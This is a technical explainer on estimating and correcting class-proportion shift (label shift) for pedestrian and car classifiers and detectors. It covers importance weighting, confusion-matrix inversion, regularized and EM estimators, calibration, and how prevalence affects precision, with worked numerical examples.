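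Removing images worked better than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton trained on fewer images of one class, the network predicted that class less often. Lowering the weight of the other class by the same factor did not undo this. They suggest discarding examples as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. To get from 10% to 40% pedestrians this way, the developer with 1,000 crops would have to discard 750 of the 900 cars.

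Later work has mostly confirmed the fading and explained more of it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyzed it formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarizes their finding that, with common losses, weights do not change the model that training finally reaches but can speed up convergence when the classes are unequal. It also cites work that overcomes the problem with a loss that adjusts the logits of each class instead of multiplying the loss by a weight. The paper is about retraining only the last layer of a network on data that the layer cannot fit perfectly. In that case, the trade-off between classes returns and the choice of weights matters again.

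Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied the early phase of training with four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by training step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weighting, it had made balanced progress on all of these by step 70. In a simplified model, they proved that distinctions among common classes emerge sooner by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance, here about 3, and that suitable weights largely remove the delay. Training reached the same end point with or without weighting.

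In a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) found that networks trained with different importance weights converged after about 230 epochs. L2 regularization restored some of the weighting's effect, but only when cats and dogs were equally common in training. Vo also tried importance weights under covariate shift and saw no gain, but this result is weak evidence because even the comparison model without shift scored about 50% on a two-class task.

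Class weights may still have an effect in ordinary practice, where training often stops much earlier than in these experiments. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. A detector trained for a few dozen epochs with an L2 penalty will probably respond somewhat to class weights, but nobody can tell how much from the weights alone.

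### Retraining or correcting the scores

This uncertainty is a good reason to train without weights and correct the scores afterwards. To correct the scores, the developer needs to know which class proportions they reflect. After ordinary training and calibration, they reflect the source proportions. After weighted training, they could reflect the source proportions, the target proportions or something in between, depending on how much the effect of the weights has faded. If the weights had their full effect and the developer also applies the correction, the scores account for the shift twice, and a crop that should score 0.72 gets 0.94.

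Correcting the scores is also much less work than retraining the network. It takes one multiplication per class and a division, works on a network that the developer cannot retrain, and is easy to reverse when the class proportions return to their earlier values. Retraining requires the labeled source data and a new round of testing each time the proportions change.

Alexandari and colleagues compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images. Correcting calibrated scores outperformed two methods that retrain the classifier with weights. But the methods estimated the class proportions in the target data differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining.

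Retraining with weights can still help when the model is too simple to fit the data, as in Shimodaira's analysis of covariate shift, because the weights then change what the model learns. The correction can only rescale the classifier's existing scores, so if a cyclist and a parked motorcycle get the same score, no class weight will separate them.

### Why the two assumptions rarely hold together

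A classifier's scores need no correction under covariate shift, because p(y|x) stays the same, but under label shift they need the full correction for the change in class frequencies. These two rules rarely conflict, because a short proof shows that the two assumptions are almost never true at once.

The importance weight is q(x)/p(x) under covariate shift, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) proves the converse, that a weight which depends only on the input implies covariate shift. Under label shift the weight is q(y)/p(y). If both assumptions hold, then

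q(x)/p(x) = q(y)/p(y) for every x and y that occur together in the source

Take a blurred crop x that could show either a pedestrian or a car. It occurs with both classes, so the equation applies to both:

q(pedestrian)/p(pedestrian) = q(x)/p(x) = q(car)/p(car)

The two classes therefore have the same ratio. Call it c. The target proportions must sum to 1, and they are c times the source proportions, which also sum to 1, so c = 1. The class proportions have not changed. Since p(x|y) has not changed either, there is no shift at all. (Strictly, a single ambiguous crop is not enough, and such crops must have some positive probability in the source.)

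With more classes, the same argument applies to any two whose appearances overlap. Suppose that a car can look like a van in the camera's images, but neither can look like a pedestrian, and that the source has 60% cars, 30% vans and 10% pedestrians. If the target has 40% cars, 20% vans and 40% pedestrians, the ratio of target to source frequency is 2/3 for both cars and vans, and 4 for pedestrians. Label shift and covariate shift then both hold, and the correction does not change the scores, because the only classes that can be confused have the same ratio. If the target instead has 30% cars, 30% vans and 40% pedestrians, the ratios for cars and vans are 1/2 and 1. Under label shift, a crop that could show either vehicle is then more likely than in the source to show a van, so covariate shift cannot also hold.

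Overlap can also link classes through intermediate ones. If some crops could show a van or a car, and others a car or a motorcycle, all three classes must have the same ratio, even if no crop could show both a van and a motorcycle. If one kind of crop, such as a dark smudge, could show any class, then every class is linked, and both assumptions can hold only if nothing has changed.

The choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift matters more when the image is ambiguous. A person a few meters away in daylight might get a pedestrian score of 0.999, which the label-shift correction raises to 0.9998, a difference with no practical effect. A distant, blurred figure with a score of 0.30 keeps that score under covariate shift but gets 0.72 under label shift. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, notes that the available data alone cannot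 decide between the two assumptions. Fog and darkness produce more of these ambiguous crops, but they also change how pedestrians and cars look, and the derivation of the 0.72 does not apply when they do.

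## Estimating the new class proportions without labels

The correction in the previous section raised a pedestrian score from 0.30 to 0.72, but it relied on knowing that 40% of the target crops show pedestrians. The developer usually doesn't know this proportion, but does have a trained classifier, some labeled source crops held out from training, and many unlabeled target crops.

Counting the classifier's predictions generally gives the wrong class proportions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier classifies 80% of pedestrians and 10% of cars in the held-out crops as pedestrians. Pedestrians make up 10% of the source, so it classifies 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of the source crops as pedestrians, well above the true share. After the match, it classifies 38% of the crops as pedestrians. With these error rates, the count is too high when pedestrians make up less than a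 third of the crops and too low when they make up more.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

Under label shift, the developer can correct the count with the error rates from the source. A prediction depends only on the image, and images of each class look as they did before, so the classifier still calls 80% of pedestrians and 10% of cars "pedestrian". If q is the unknown share of pedestrians in the target, then

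0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.38

which gives q = 0.28/0.7 = 0.40.

With more classes there is one such equation for each predicted class. Writing ŷ for the prediction,

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The left-hand side is the share of target crops that receive the prediction ŷ, and it can be measured without labels. The rates p(ŷ|y) form the source confusion matrix C. In matrix form the system is r = Cq, where r lists the shares of the predictions and q lists the target class proportions. The solution is q = C⁻¹r. Lipton and colleagues call this method black box shift estimation (BBSE).

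BBSE can also find the class weights directly. Multiplying each rate p(ŷ|y) by p(y) turns the matrix entries into joint frequencies and the unknowns into the weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y). In the example, the two equations are 0.08w₁ + 0.09w₂ = 0.38 and 0.02w₁ + 0.81w₂ = 0.62, which give a weight of 4 for pedestrians and 2/3 for cars, as in the previous section.

Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966. They added a proof that it works for classifiers of inputs as large as images, and a bound on its error.

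The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it can work even if the scores are badly calibrated and the classifier is inaccurate. It requires label shift, some source examples of every class in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. With two classes, such as pedestrians and cars, the matrix is invertible whenever the classifier predicts "pedestrian" at different rates for the two. With pedestrians, cars and vans, the matrix is not invertible if the classifier predicts each class at the same rate for cars as for vans. The predictions then still determine the share of pedestrians, but not how the vehicles divide between cars and vans.

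Lipton and colleagues suggest using scores instead of yes-or-no predictions if the matrix is not invertible, so the developer compares average scores. Suppose the classifier gives a calibrated score of 0.47 (0.08/0.17) to every crop it calls "pedestrian" and 0.024 (0.02/0.83) to every other crop. The average score is then 0.38 for source pedestrians, 0.07 for source cars and 0.19 for the target crops. Solving the same kind of equation again gives an estimate of 40% pedestrians in the target crops.

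### Negative weights and regularization

With two classes, the BBSE estimate is

q = (share called "pedestrian" − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The denominator in the example is 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the 38% changes q by 1.4 points. For a weaker classifier that labels 30% of pedestrians and 20% of cars as pedestrians, the denominator is 0.1, and the same error changes q by 10 points.

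The error rates are themselves estimates. If 1,000 held-out crops include 100 pedestrians, the detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. With 1,000 target crops, the standard error of q is about 3.3 points. Collecting more unlabeled target crops would reduce it, but even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.4 points.

Noise can also make the estimate negative. Suppose the street has no pedestrians and the developer collects 200 crops of cars. The classifier should produce about 20 false alarms. If it produces only 14, it labels 7% of the crops as pedestrians, and the formula gives (0.07 − 0.10)/0.7, or about −4%, which makes the pedestrian weight about −0.4. Negative estimates are therefore most likely for classes that have nearly disappeared from the target. Weights are also noisy for classes that were rare in the source, because dividing by p(y) = 0.1 multiplies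 any error in q(y) by ten.

A negative weight can't be a ratio of probabilities, and in training it would reward the network for misclassifying pedestrians. Alexandari and colleagues describe setting negative weights to zero as the usual remedy. This is also unsafe because it would make the corrected pedestrian score zero for every crop, even one showing a person directly in front of the car.

The error bound of Lipton and colleagues shows what else affects the noise. Up to a constant, the squared error of the weights is at most

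(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where n is the number of held-out source examples, m the number of target examples, k the number of classes, ‖w‖ the length of the list of weights, and σ the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of joint frequencies. A small σ means that the matrix is close to non-invertible. For a perfect classifier σ equals the frequency of the rarest class, so rare classes remain a problem however good the classifier is. The bound is of little use for choosing a sample size. By its conditions, it would apply to the running example only from about 160,000 held-out crops.

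Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, reduced the noise by adding a penalty. Their method, RLLS, no longer solves the equations exactly. As *RLSbench* (2023) states it, RLLS chooses the weights that minimize

‖Jw − r‖ + λ‖w − 1‖

where J is the matrix of joint frequencies and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the target predictions, and the second measures how far they are from 1, the value for no shift. Regularization thus accepts some bias toward the source proportions in return for less noise. For example, moving the weights 4 and 2/3 halfway to 1 gives 2.5 and 0.83, which correspond to 25% pedestrians. That would be a bad trade with thousands of crops but may be a good one with fifty. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on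 MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, especially with few samples and large shifts.

### Expectation-maximization

Anyone who knew the class of every target crop could find the proportions by counting, and anyone who knew the proportions could correct the score of every crop. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, alternate between the two, starting from the source proportions. Their method is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for estimation with missing data. Let q_t(y) be the estimate after t rounds. The expectation step applies the correction formula from the previous section to every target crop x, with the weights q_t(y)/p(y), and so gives the corrected scores q_t(y|x). The maximization step averages them over the N target crops:

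q_{t+1}(y) = (1/N) Σ_x q_t(y|x)

In the example the starting proportion is 10%, so the first expectation step changes nothing. The average score is 0.38 × 0.47 + 0.62 × 0.024 = 0.19, and this becomes the proportion for the next round:

| Round | Assumed share of pedestrians | Score if called "pedestrian" | Score if called "car" | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
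| 2 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| limit | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Each round roughly halves the estimate's distance from 0.40. At 0.40, the average of the corrected scores equals the proportion used to correct them, so the estimate stops changing. EM also produces the corrected scores.

Each round raises the likelihood, the probability of the observed target crops under the assumed proportions, or leaves it unchanged. For crops x₁ to x_N this probability is

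L(q) = Π_k Σ_y p(x_k|y) q(y)

Bayes' rule again replaces the unknown p(x|y) by p(y|x) p(x)/p(y), and p(x) does not depend on q. Taking logarithms gives

log L(q) = constant + Σ_k log Σ_y [p(y|x_k)/p(y)] q(y)

Computing this log-likelihood requires only the classifier's scores and the source proportions. Saerens and colleagues warned that EM could stop at a local maximum, a point higher than its surroundings but not the highest overall, though this never happened in their simulations. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so it has no separate lower peaks. Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of q, which is concave, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. In the example, the log-likelihood per crop is 0.38 log(0.1 + 0.7q) + 0.62 log(0.9 − 0.7q), which rises from −0.79 at q = 0.10 to −0.66 at q = 0.40 and then falls.

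The function is concave, but its top is flat if the classifier cannot distinguish two classes, so many proportions fit equally well. EM also has to start with a positive share for every class, because the correction multiplies by the current share and a share of zero stays zero.

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with inverting the confusion matrix, which was already the standard method in 2002. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with other proportions. When the true share of the first class was 10%, EM gave an average estimate of 14.7% over ten runs, and inverting the confusion matrix gave 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, EM gave 85.6% and matrix inversion gave 80.9%. Five rounds of EM were always enough. At the 10% share, correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1%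 to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true proportions.

The comparison probably somewhat understates how well the confusion-matrix method works, because Saerens and colleagues estimated the matrix on the training data. A network usually makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data, and underestimating the errors pulls the estimated proportions toward the middle, which is the pattern they found. Lipton and colleagues use held-out data instead.

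### The same data give 19% or 40%

The first round of EM averages the uncorrected scores, which is also Tasche's formula for class proportions under covariate shift, q(y) = E_q[p(y|x)]. The 19% estimate is therefore correct if covariate shift holds for the classifier's predictions, and the 40% estimate is correct if label shift holds. Running EM to the end assumes label shift, so it adds no evidence about which estimate is right.

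Under label shift, the classifier still calls 80% of pedestrians and 10% of cars "pedestrian", but 84% of the crops it calls "pedestrian" now show one, up from 47%. Under covariate shift, that share stays at 47%, but the classifier would have to call 92% of pedestrians and 25% of cars "pedestrian", so objects of the same class would have to look different from before.

The quality of the fit does not show whether label shift holds. With two classes and only yes-or-no predictions, label shift can account perfectly for any share of "pedestrian" predictions between 10% and 80%. An estimator will therefore return a plausible number in fog even if label shift does not hold there.

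A few labels can distinguish label shift from covariate shift here. In a hand-labeled sample of 50 target crops that the classifier predicted to be "pedestrian", about 42 should show pedestrians under label shift and about 24 under covariate shift. Sampling error is unlikely to account for a difference that large. A count far from both would suggest that neither assumption holds.

### Why EM needs calibrated scores

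BBSE uses the network's predictions and measures their error rates on held-out data, while EM assumes the scores are already calibrated. The scores of 0.47 and 0.024 in the example were calibrated by construction. If the network instead gave 0.30 to the crops it calls "pedestrian" and 0.01 to the others, its predictions would not change, so BBSE with yes-or-no predictions would still return 40%. EM would converge to 20%. On new source crops, where nothing has shifted, the EM estimate would fall toward 0% instead of staying at 10%.

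Setting p(y) in the formula to the average score on the source, instead of the frequency of the labels, partly fixes the second failure. Alexandari and colleagues proved that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns the source proportions only if p(y) is set this way. The average score here is 0.17 × 0.30 + 0.83 × 0.01, or about 6%. With that value, EM stays at 6% when nothing has shifted, which corresponds to a weight of 1. After the match it returns 35%, which gives pedestrians a weight of 0.35/0.06, or about 5.8, instead of the correct 4, so the scores still need calibrating.

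The most popular way to calibrate a network is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. It can make a network less confident, but it cannot correct a bias against one class. In the example, a temperature of about 7 corrects the score 0.30 to 0.47 but also raises 0.01 to 0.35. Bias-corrected temperature scaling, which Alexandari and colleagues introduced, adds one constant per class to the logits. A temperature of 1.05 and a constant of 0.69 in favor of pedestrians correct both scores. Vector scaling, an older method, also adds a constant per class but scales each class's logit separately.

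Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, can favor the wrong method for EM. It compares scores with accuracy only for the class that the network predicts, while EM adds up the scores of all classes. Earlier work had found vector scaling slightly worse than plain temperature scaling by this measure, but Alexandari and colleagues found that plain temperature scaling left EM's sums systematically biased on CIFAR-10.

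### Calibrated EM against the confusion matrix

Alexandari and colleagues tested the estimators on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and retinal images graded for diabetic damage. They created label shift by resampling the test images to randomly drawn class proportions, using a parameter α to control how uneven the proportions were. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a typical draw gives one class almost half of the images and leaves six classes with less than 1% each. With α = 10, most classes stay between 5% and 15%.

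The table shows the median squared error of the weights on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 1,000, with α = 0.1 and 8,000 images each for calibration and testing. BBSE and RLLS use scores here.

| Estimator | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 7.95 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| BBSE | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| RLLS | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Without calibration, EM is by far the worst of the three. Temperature scaling barely helps it, while the extra constants reduce its error more than 30-fold. A value of 0.22 in the table means the weights are typically off by about 0.015, compared with about 0.03 for RLLS. Calibration hardly changes BBSE and RLLS, as expected, because these methods measure the classifier's errors themselves.

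In the retinal images, 73% of the eyes in the source data were healthy. When that share rose to 90%, with 1,500 images, the median squared error was 0.010 for EM with bias correction, 0.014 for BBSE and 0.022 for RLLS. When the share fell to 50%, with 500 images, EM with bias correction still had the lowest error of the three, at 0.40, but EM without any calibration did slightly better, at 0.35. A few hundred images may be too few to fit the calibration well.

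RLLS can estimate the weights more accurately than EM when the shift is mild. On CIFAR-100 with mild shift (α = 10) and 10,000 images, RLLS had an error of 0.074 and EM with vector scaling had 0.090. With strong shift, RLLS had an error of 0.224 and EM had 0.086. RLLS pulls the weights toward 1, so it should do best when the true weights are close to 1. All these comparisons are of the estimated weights, and Alexandari and colleagues did not retrain any network with them, so their results do not show how the estimators compare after retraining.

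Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explained why calibrated EM tends to outperform BBSE. Both methods summarize each image by a simpler quantity z and look for class weights that make the source distribution of z match the target distribution. BBSE uses the predicted class as z, while EM uses the full list of scores. To match the distributions, BBSE solves equations and EM maximizes a likelihood.

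To find out which difference matters, Garg and colleagues built a hybrid that replaces each image's scores with the class frequencies among source images that received the same prediction, then maximizes the likelihood. These replacement scores are always calibrated. The running example uses scores of this kind, 0.47 and 0.024, which is why EM and BBSE agree on 40%. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and synthetic data, the hybrid performed about as well as BBSE. EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the other methods, depending on the size of the shift. EM's advantage therefore comes from its finer scores, not from maximizing a likelihood.

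Coarse scores make the estimate less precise because BBSE counts a person in plain view and a dark shape that just crosses the threshold equally, as one "pedestrian" each. Suppose finer scores divide the crops into four groups, which contain 60%, 20%, 18% and 2% of the pedestrians and 1%, 9%, 20% and 70% of the cars. The first two groups together are the crops that the classifier labels "pedestrian". If 40% of the target crops are pedestrians and the rates for each group are known, sorting 1,000 crops into four groups estimates the pedestrian proportion as precisely as sorting about 1,240 crops into two.

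Garg and colleagues also proved when EM finds the true weights as the target data grow. Two conditions are sufficient: the scores are calibrated, and the confusion matrix computed from them is invertible. Calibration has a strict meaning here. Among all source images that receive the same full list of scores, the frequency of every class has to equal its score. Checking each class separately is not enough. For finite data they bound the error of the weights by a sum:

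error ≤ (1/σ) × (sampling term + calibration term)

Here σ is small when the classes are hard to separate by their scores (the full result has a separate σ for each term). The sampling term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of target images. The calibration term shrinks only with more labeled source images, and only as far as the calibration method can represent the necessary correction. A million unlabeled crops recorded by a car can therefore make the sampling term negligible, but the estimated proportions can still be wrong because of calibration error.

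EM with bias-corrected calibration is a sensible first choice when label shift holds and a few thousand labeled source images are available. BBSE or RLLS is preferable if the classifier returns only predicted classes, or if the developer cannot calibrate its scores well.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) tries to improve on calibrated EM while keeping the label shift assumption. Its method, LEIP, first counts the predicted classes of the images with the most confident predictions. It then takes the remaining images one at a time, in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each image's scores with the current proportions, and adds the most likely class to the count. Finally, it corrects and counts all the images again. Zhang and colleagues argue that LEIP needs a weaker form of calibration than EM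 because it uses only the most likely class after each correction.

The tests of LEIP used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with 50 random shifts per setting. The figures below are 1,000 times the mean squared error of the weights on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 labeled images for calibration.

| Shift and calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, none | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| α = 0.1, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
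| α = 1, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 1.47 | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| α = 10, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.33 |

LEIP beat EM on both datasets in every setting with bias-corrected temperature scaling or vector scaling. The gains were smaller on MNIST, such as a drop from 0.30 to 0.28 at α = 0.1 with 1,500 labeled images. RLLS was much better than both LEIP and EM on CIFAR-10 under strong shift without calibration, and LEIP was slightly worse than EM on MNIST with plain temperature scaling. The practical improvement is also modest. At α = 1, the typical error of a weight on CIFAR-10 fell from about 0.035 to 0.024, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point for a class that makes up 10% of the source.

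Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LEIP needs an accurate classifier that is confident about most images. It would fail on the running example, where the most confident predictions are all cars, because the count would start with no pedestrians and the correction would keep their share at zero. Even with a better classifier, counting the most likely classes does not generally converge to the true proportions as data accumulate, whereas calibrated EM and BBSE do. LEIP's results on clear photographs may therefore not carry over to small or blurred crops.

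*Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) addresses the noise in BBSE's confusion matrix. The method treats both the matrix and the target proportions as uncertain and returns a range of plausible proportions instead of a single estimate. It also assumes that similar classes have similar proportions and similar error patterns, with similarity taken from the class names or from image features. This assumption should help most when there are many classes and few examples of each. On a street, though, similar classes need not change together; rain may remove the cyclists and leave the motorcyclists, for example. Kimura proves that the error from a wrong choice of similarities fades as data accumulate.

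In Kimura's experiments, the sum of the absolute errors in the proportions fell from 0.052 with the best earlier method to 0.025 with the new one on CIFAR-10, and from 0.71 to 0.22 on CIFAR-100. These comparisons deserve some caution. The table lists an error of 2.10 for EM on CIFAR-100, but two sets of proportions that each sum to 1 can differ by at most 2. It also lists EM and maximum likelihood as separate methods with quite different errors, although EM maximizes that same likelihood. The description of the baselines mentions tuning on held-out data for maximum likelihood but no calibration for EM, so it is unclear whether the new method beats well-calibrated EM.

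Other methods add a prior to EM itself. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes MAPLS, which places a Dirichlet prior on the class proportions. This works much like adding imaginary labeled examples to the average in the maximization step. The paper extends the Bayesian approach to update the estimate after each new sample. It also notes that most evaluations of label shift estimators use fairly small datasets and rarely consider training data with unequal class sizes, which are usually very unequal in street scenes.

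A better estimate of the proportions does not guarantee better decisions. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the scores with the estimated weights, accuracy rose slightly under strong shift (α = 0.1), but recall averaged over the classes fell by a significant margin. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. The correction itself lowers recall. If pedestrians drop from 10% to 2% of the crops, a pedestrian score of 0.70 becomes 0.30, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports a pedestrian. The classifier makes fewer errors overall because it raises fewer false alarms, but it misses a larger share of the pedestrians. A developer who considers a missed pedestrian worse than a false alarm should still correct the scores and then lower the threshold.

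## What class proportions mean for an object detector

The corrections so far assume that each input has one label, such as "pedestrian" for a crop. A detector's input is a whole street scene, and the label is a set of boxes with their classes. The set may be empty or contain forty objects. Taken literally, label shift would mean that the frequencies of these sets change, while scenes with the same set look as they did before. Nobody could estimate the weights q(y)/p(y) for these sets, because hardly any set occurs twice.

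*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) introduces label shift with the example of a self-driving car whose detector is used in a new city with a different mix of pedestrians and cars. However, its experiments use CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where each photograph has a single label. The tests of BBSE and EM in the previous section have the same limitation.

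Deshmukh and colleagues argue that the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which justifies feature alignment, does not directly apply to detectors. The bound assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but the second stage of a detector works on boxes from the first stage, so retraining the network changes those inputs. The bound also assumes an error that is averaged over examples, and mAP is not such an average because it depends on the ranking of all predictions together.

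### Four quantities that can shift

Four things can change in a detector's data: the mix of classes among the objects, the number of objects per image, the share of proposals that show only background, and the sizes and positions of the boxes. The invented scenes below show why it matters which one changes. In them, the detector makes 300 proposals per image, and five of these fall on each object.

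| Scene | Cars per image | Pedestrians per image | Pedestrians among objects | Pedestrians among proposals | Background among proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.8% | 92% |
| Rush hour | 9 | 1 | 10% | 1.7% | 83% |
| After the match | 3 | 2 | 40% | 3.3% | 92% |

At rush hour the class mix is the same as in training, so a correction based on it would leave every score unchanged, even though a proposal is twice as likely to show a pedestrian as it was in training. After the match the class mix changes, while the number of objects and the share of background stay the same.

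A change in box sizes usually breaks the label shift assumption. If the crowd after the match stands farther from the camera, pedestrians appear smaller, so p(x|y) has changed even though the light has not. Small boxes are also harder to get right. A 5-pixel sideways error leaves an IoU of 0.90 for a 100-by-100-pixel box but only 0.33 for a 10-by-10-pixel box, which then counts as a false positive at the usual threshold of 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting people in infrared drone images, proposes a different measure of overlap for this reason. Treating near and distant pedestrians as two classes might restore label shift, but the developer would then have to estimate more error rates from the same labeled data.

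Objects in one image are not independent samples. Pedestrians often walk in groups and share the same light, so ten crops from one image usually carry less information than ten crops from ten images. If the classifier's predictions for two crops from the same image have a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 crops, ten from each of 100 images, carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 270 independent ones. In the BBSE example of the previous section, this correlation would raise the standard error of the pedestrian share from 2.2 to 4.2 points, counting only sampling noise in the target crops.

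Detectors also use objects as context for one another. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) tested Faster R-CNN and YOLO on images with one class of object masked at a time. Both detectors became much less accurate at finding knives when dining tables were masked, and more accurate when bowls were masked. A change in the number of cars might therefore affect a detector's recall for pedestrians, even if the pedestrians look the same.

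### From detections to objects per image

The confusion-matrix equation can be rewritten for counts. Let d_k be the average number of boxes of class k that the detector returns per image, and n_j the average number of true objects of class j. Let R_kj be the average number of class-k boxes that an object of class j produces, and b_k the average number of class-k boxes on background. Then

d_k = Σ_j R_kj n_j + b_k

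If the detector returns no duplicates, R_kk is the recall of class k and the other entries of R are confusion rates. Suppose that recall for pedestrians is 0.8, that the detector places 0.1 false pedestrian boxes per image on background, and that it never mistakes a car for a pedestrian. If it returns 0.5 pedestrian boxes per image, then

0.8n + 0.1 = 0.5

so there are 0.5 true pedestrians per image. The number of boxes equals the number of pedestrians only because the detector misses as many pedestrians as it invents, 0.1 per image. If there are also five cars per image and one car in a hundred gets a pedestrian box, those cars add 0.05 boxes, and the estimate falls to 0.44. With several classes, the developer solves all the equations at once, n = R⁻¹(d − b), and divides each count by their sum to get the class mix.

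In the confusion matrix for crops, the rates for each true class add up to 1, because every crop receives some prediction. The rates in R usually add up to less, because a detector can miss an object. The equation is about averages, so it still holds when the objects in an image depend on one another, as long as R stays the same, though the dependence makes the averages noisier.

The background term b counts boxes per image because true negatives are hard to count in detection. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives the same reason for why evaluators plot a detector's recall against the number of false positives per image instead of against a false positive rate.

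The equation therefore also assumes that background errors stay constant, which label shift for crops does not require. A new city may have more statues, posters and mannequins that the detector mistakes for pedestrians. If false boxes rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per image while the true number of pedestrians stays at 0.5, the detector returns 0.6 boxes, and the developer calculates 0.625 pedestrians, 25% too many. Recall lost in bad weather would instead lower the estimate. Background errors can matter in practice, since confusing background or another class with an object was the largest type of error in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020), ahead of missed objects.

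*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) provides some indirect evidence against the assumption. It used YOLOv8x, a one-stage detector, without retraining it, and chose a score threshold for each weather condition so that the detector would miss at most 20% of the objects in an average image. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in every condition, but it produced 1.6 false boxes per image in one condition and 6.2 in another. On night images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, meeting the same limit on misses resulted in 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

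The thresholds differed between conditions, so these figures do not measure b at a fixed threshold. But recall, background errors or both probably changed with the weather, because otherwise one threshold would have worked in all four DAWN conditions and produced about the same number of false boxes in each.

The equation also gives no usable estimate of how many pedestrians are present when the detector returns almost no boxes, as can happen on a dark street. With no pedestrian boxes, the example gives (0 − 0.1)/0.8, or about −0.13 pedestrians per image. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem for the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which corrects the apparent frequency of a condition for a test's error rates. In that study, a language model looking for defects in conversations reported none on one test set, and no correction of a zero count could recover the true rate.

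### Precision and prevalence

A detector's precision falls when pedestrians become rarer, because it still returns as many false boxes on background. Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.8 runs on a set of images containing 100 pedestrians and returns 20 false boxes. It finds 80 pedestrians, so its precision is 80/(80 + 20) = 0.80. On an equally large set with only 25 pedestrians, the same detector finds 20 and still returns 20 false boxes, so its precision is 20/(20 + 20) = 0.50.

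Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula for a classifier. For a detector it becomes

precision = recall / (recall + false boxes per true object)

In the example, the number of false boxes per pedestrian rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The formula applies at every threshold, so precision falls at every level of recall, and average precision falls too. Williams tested the formula with a simple classifier on artificial data. He used the precision-recall curve for 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases to predict the curve with 500 positive cases, and the prediction closely matched the measured curve.

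A developer can use the formula to distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the detector. Williams credits Hoiem and colleagues (2012) with a "normalized precision" that uses the same ratio of positives to negatives for every object class. Normalizing the second set in the example means counting each correct box four times, which gives 80/(80 + 20) and restores the precision of 0.80. If normalized precision also falls, something other than the number of pedestrians has changed.

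Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with real data from finance. Their detector is a simple rule that looks for sudden price moves caused by economic announcements, and official calendars show which detections are real. They applied it to three sets of time windows:

| Share of windows with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
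| 82% | 0.91 |
| 10.5% | 0.18 |

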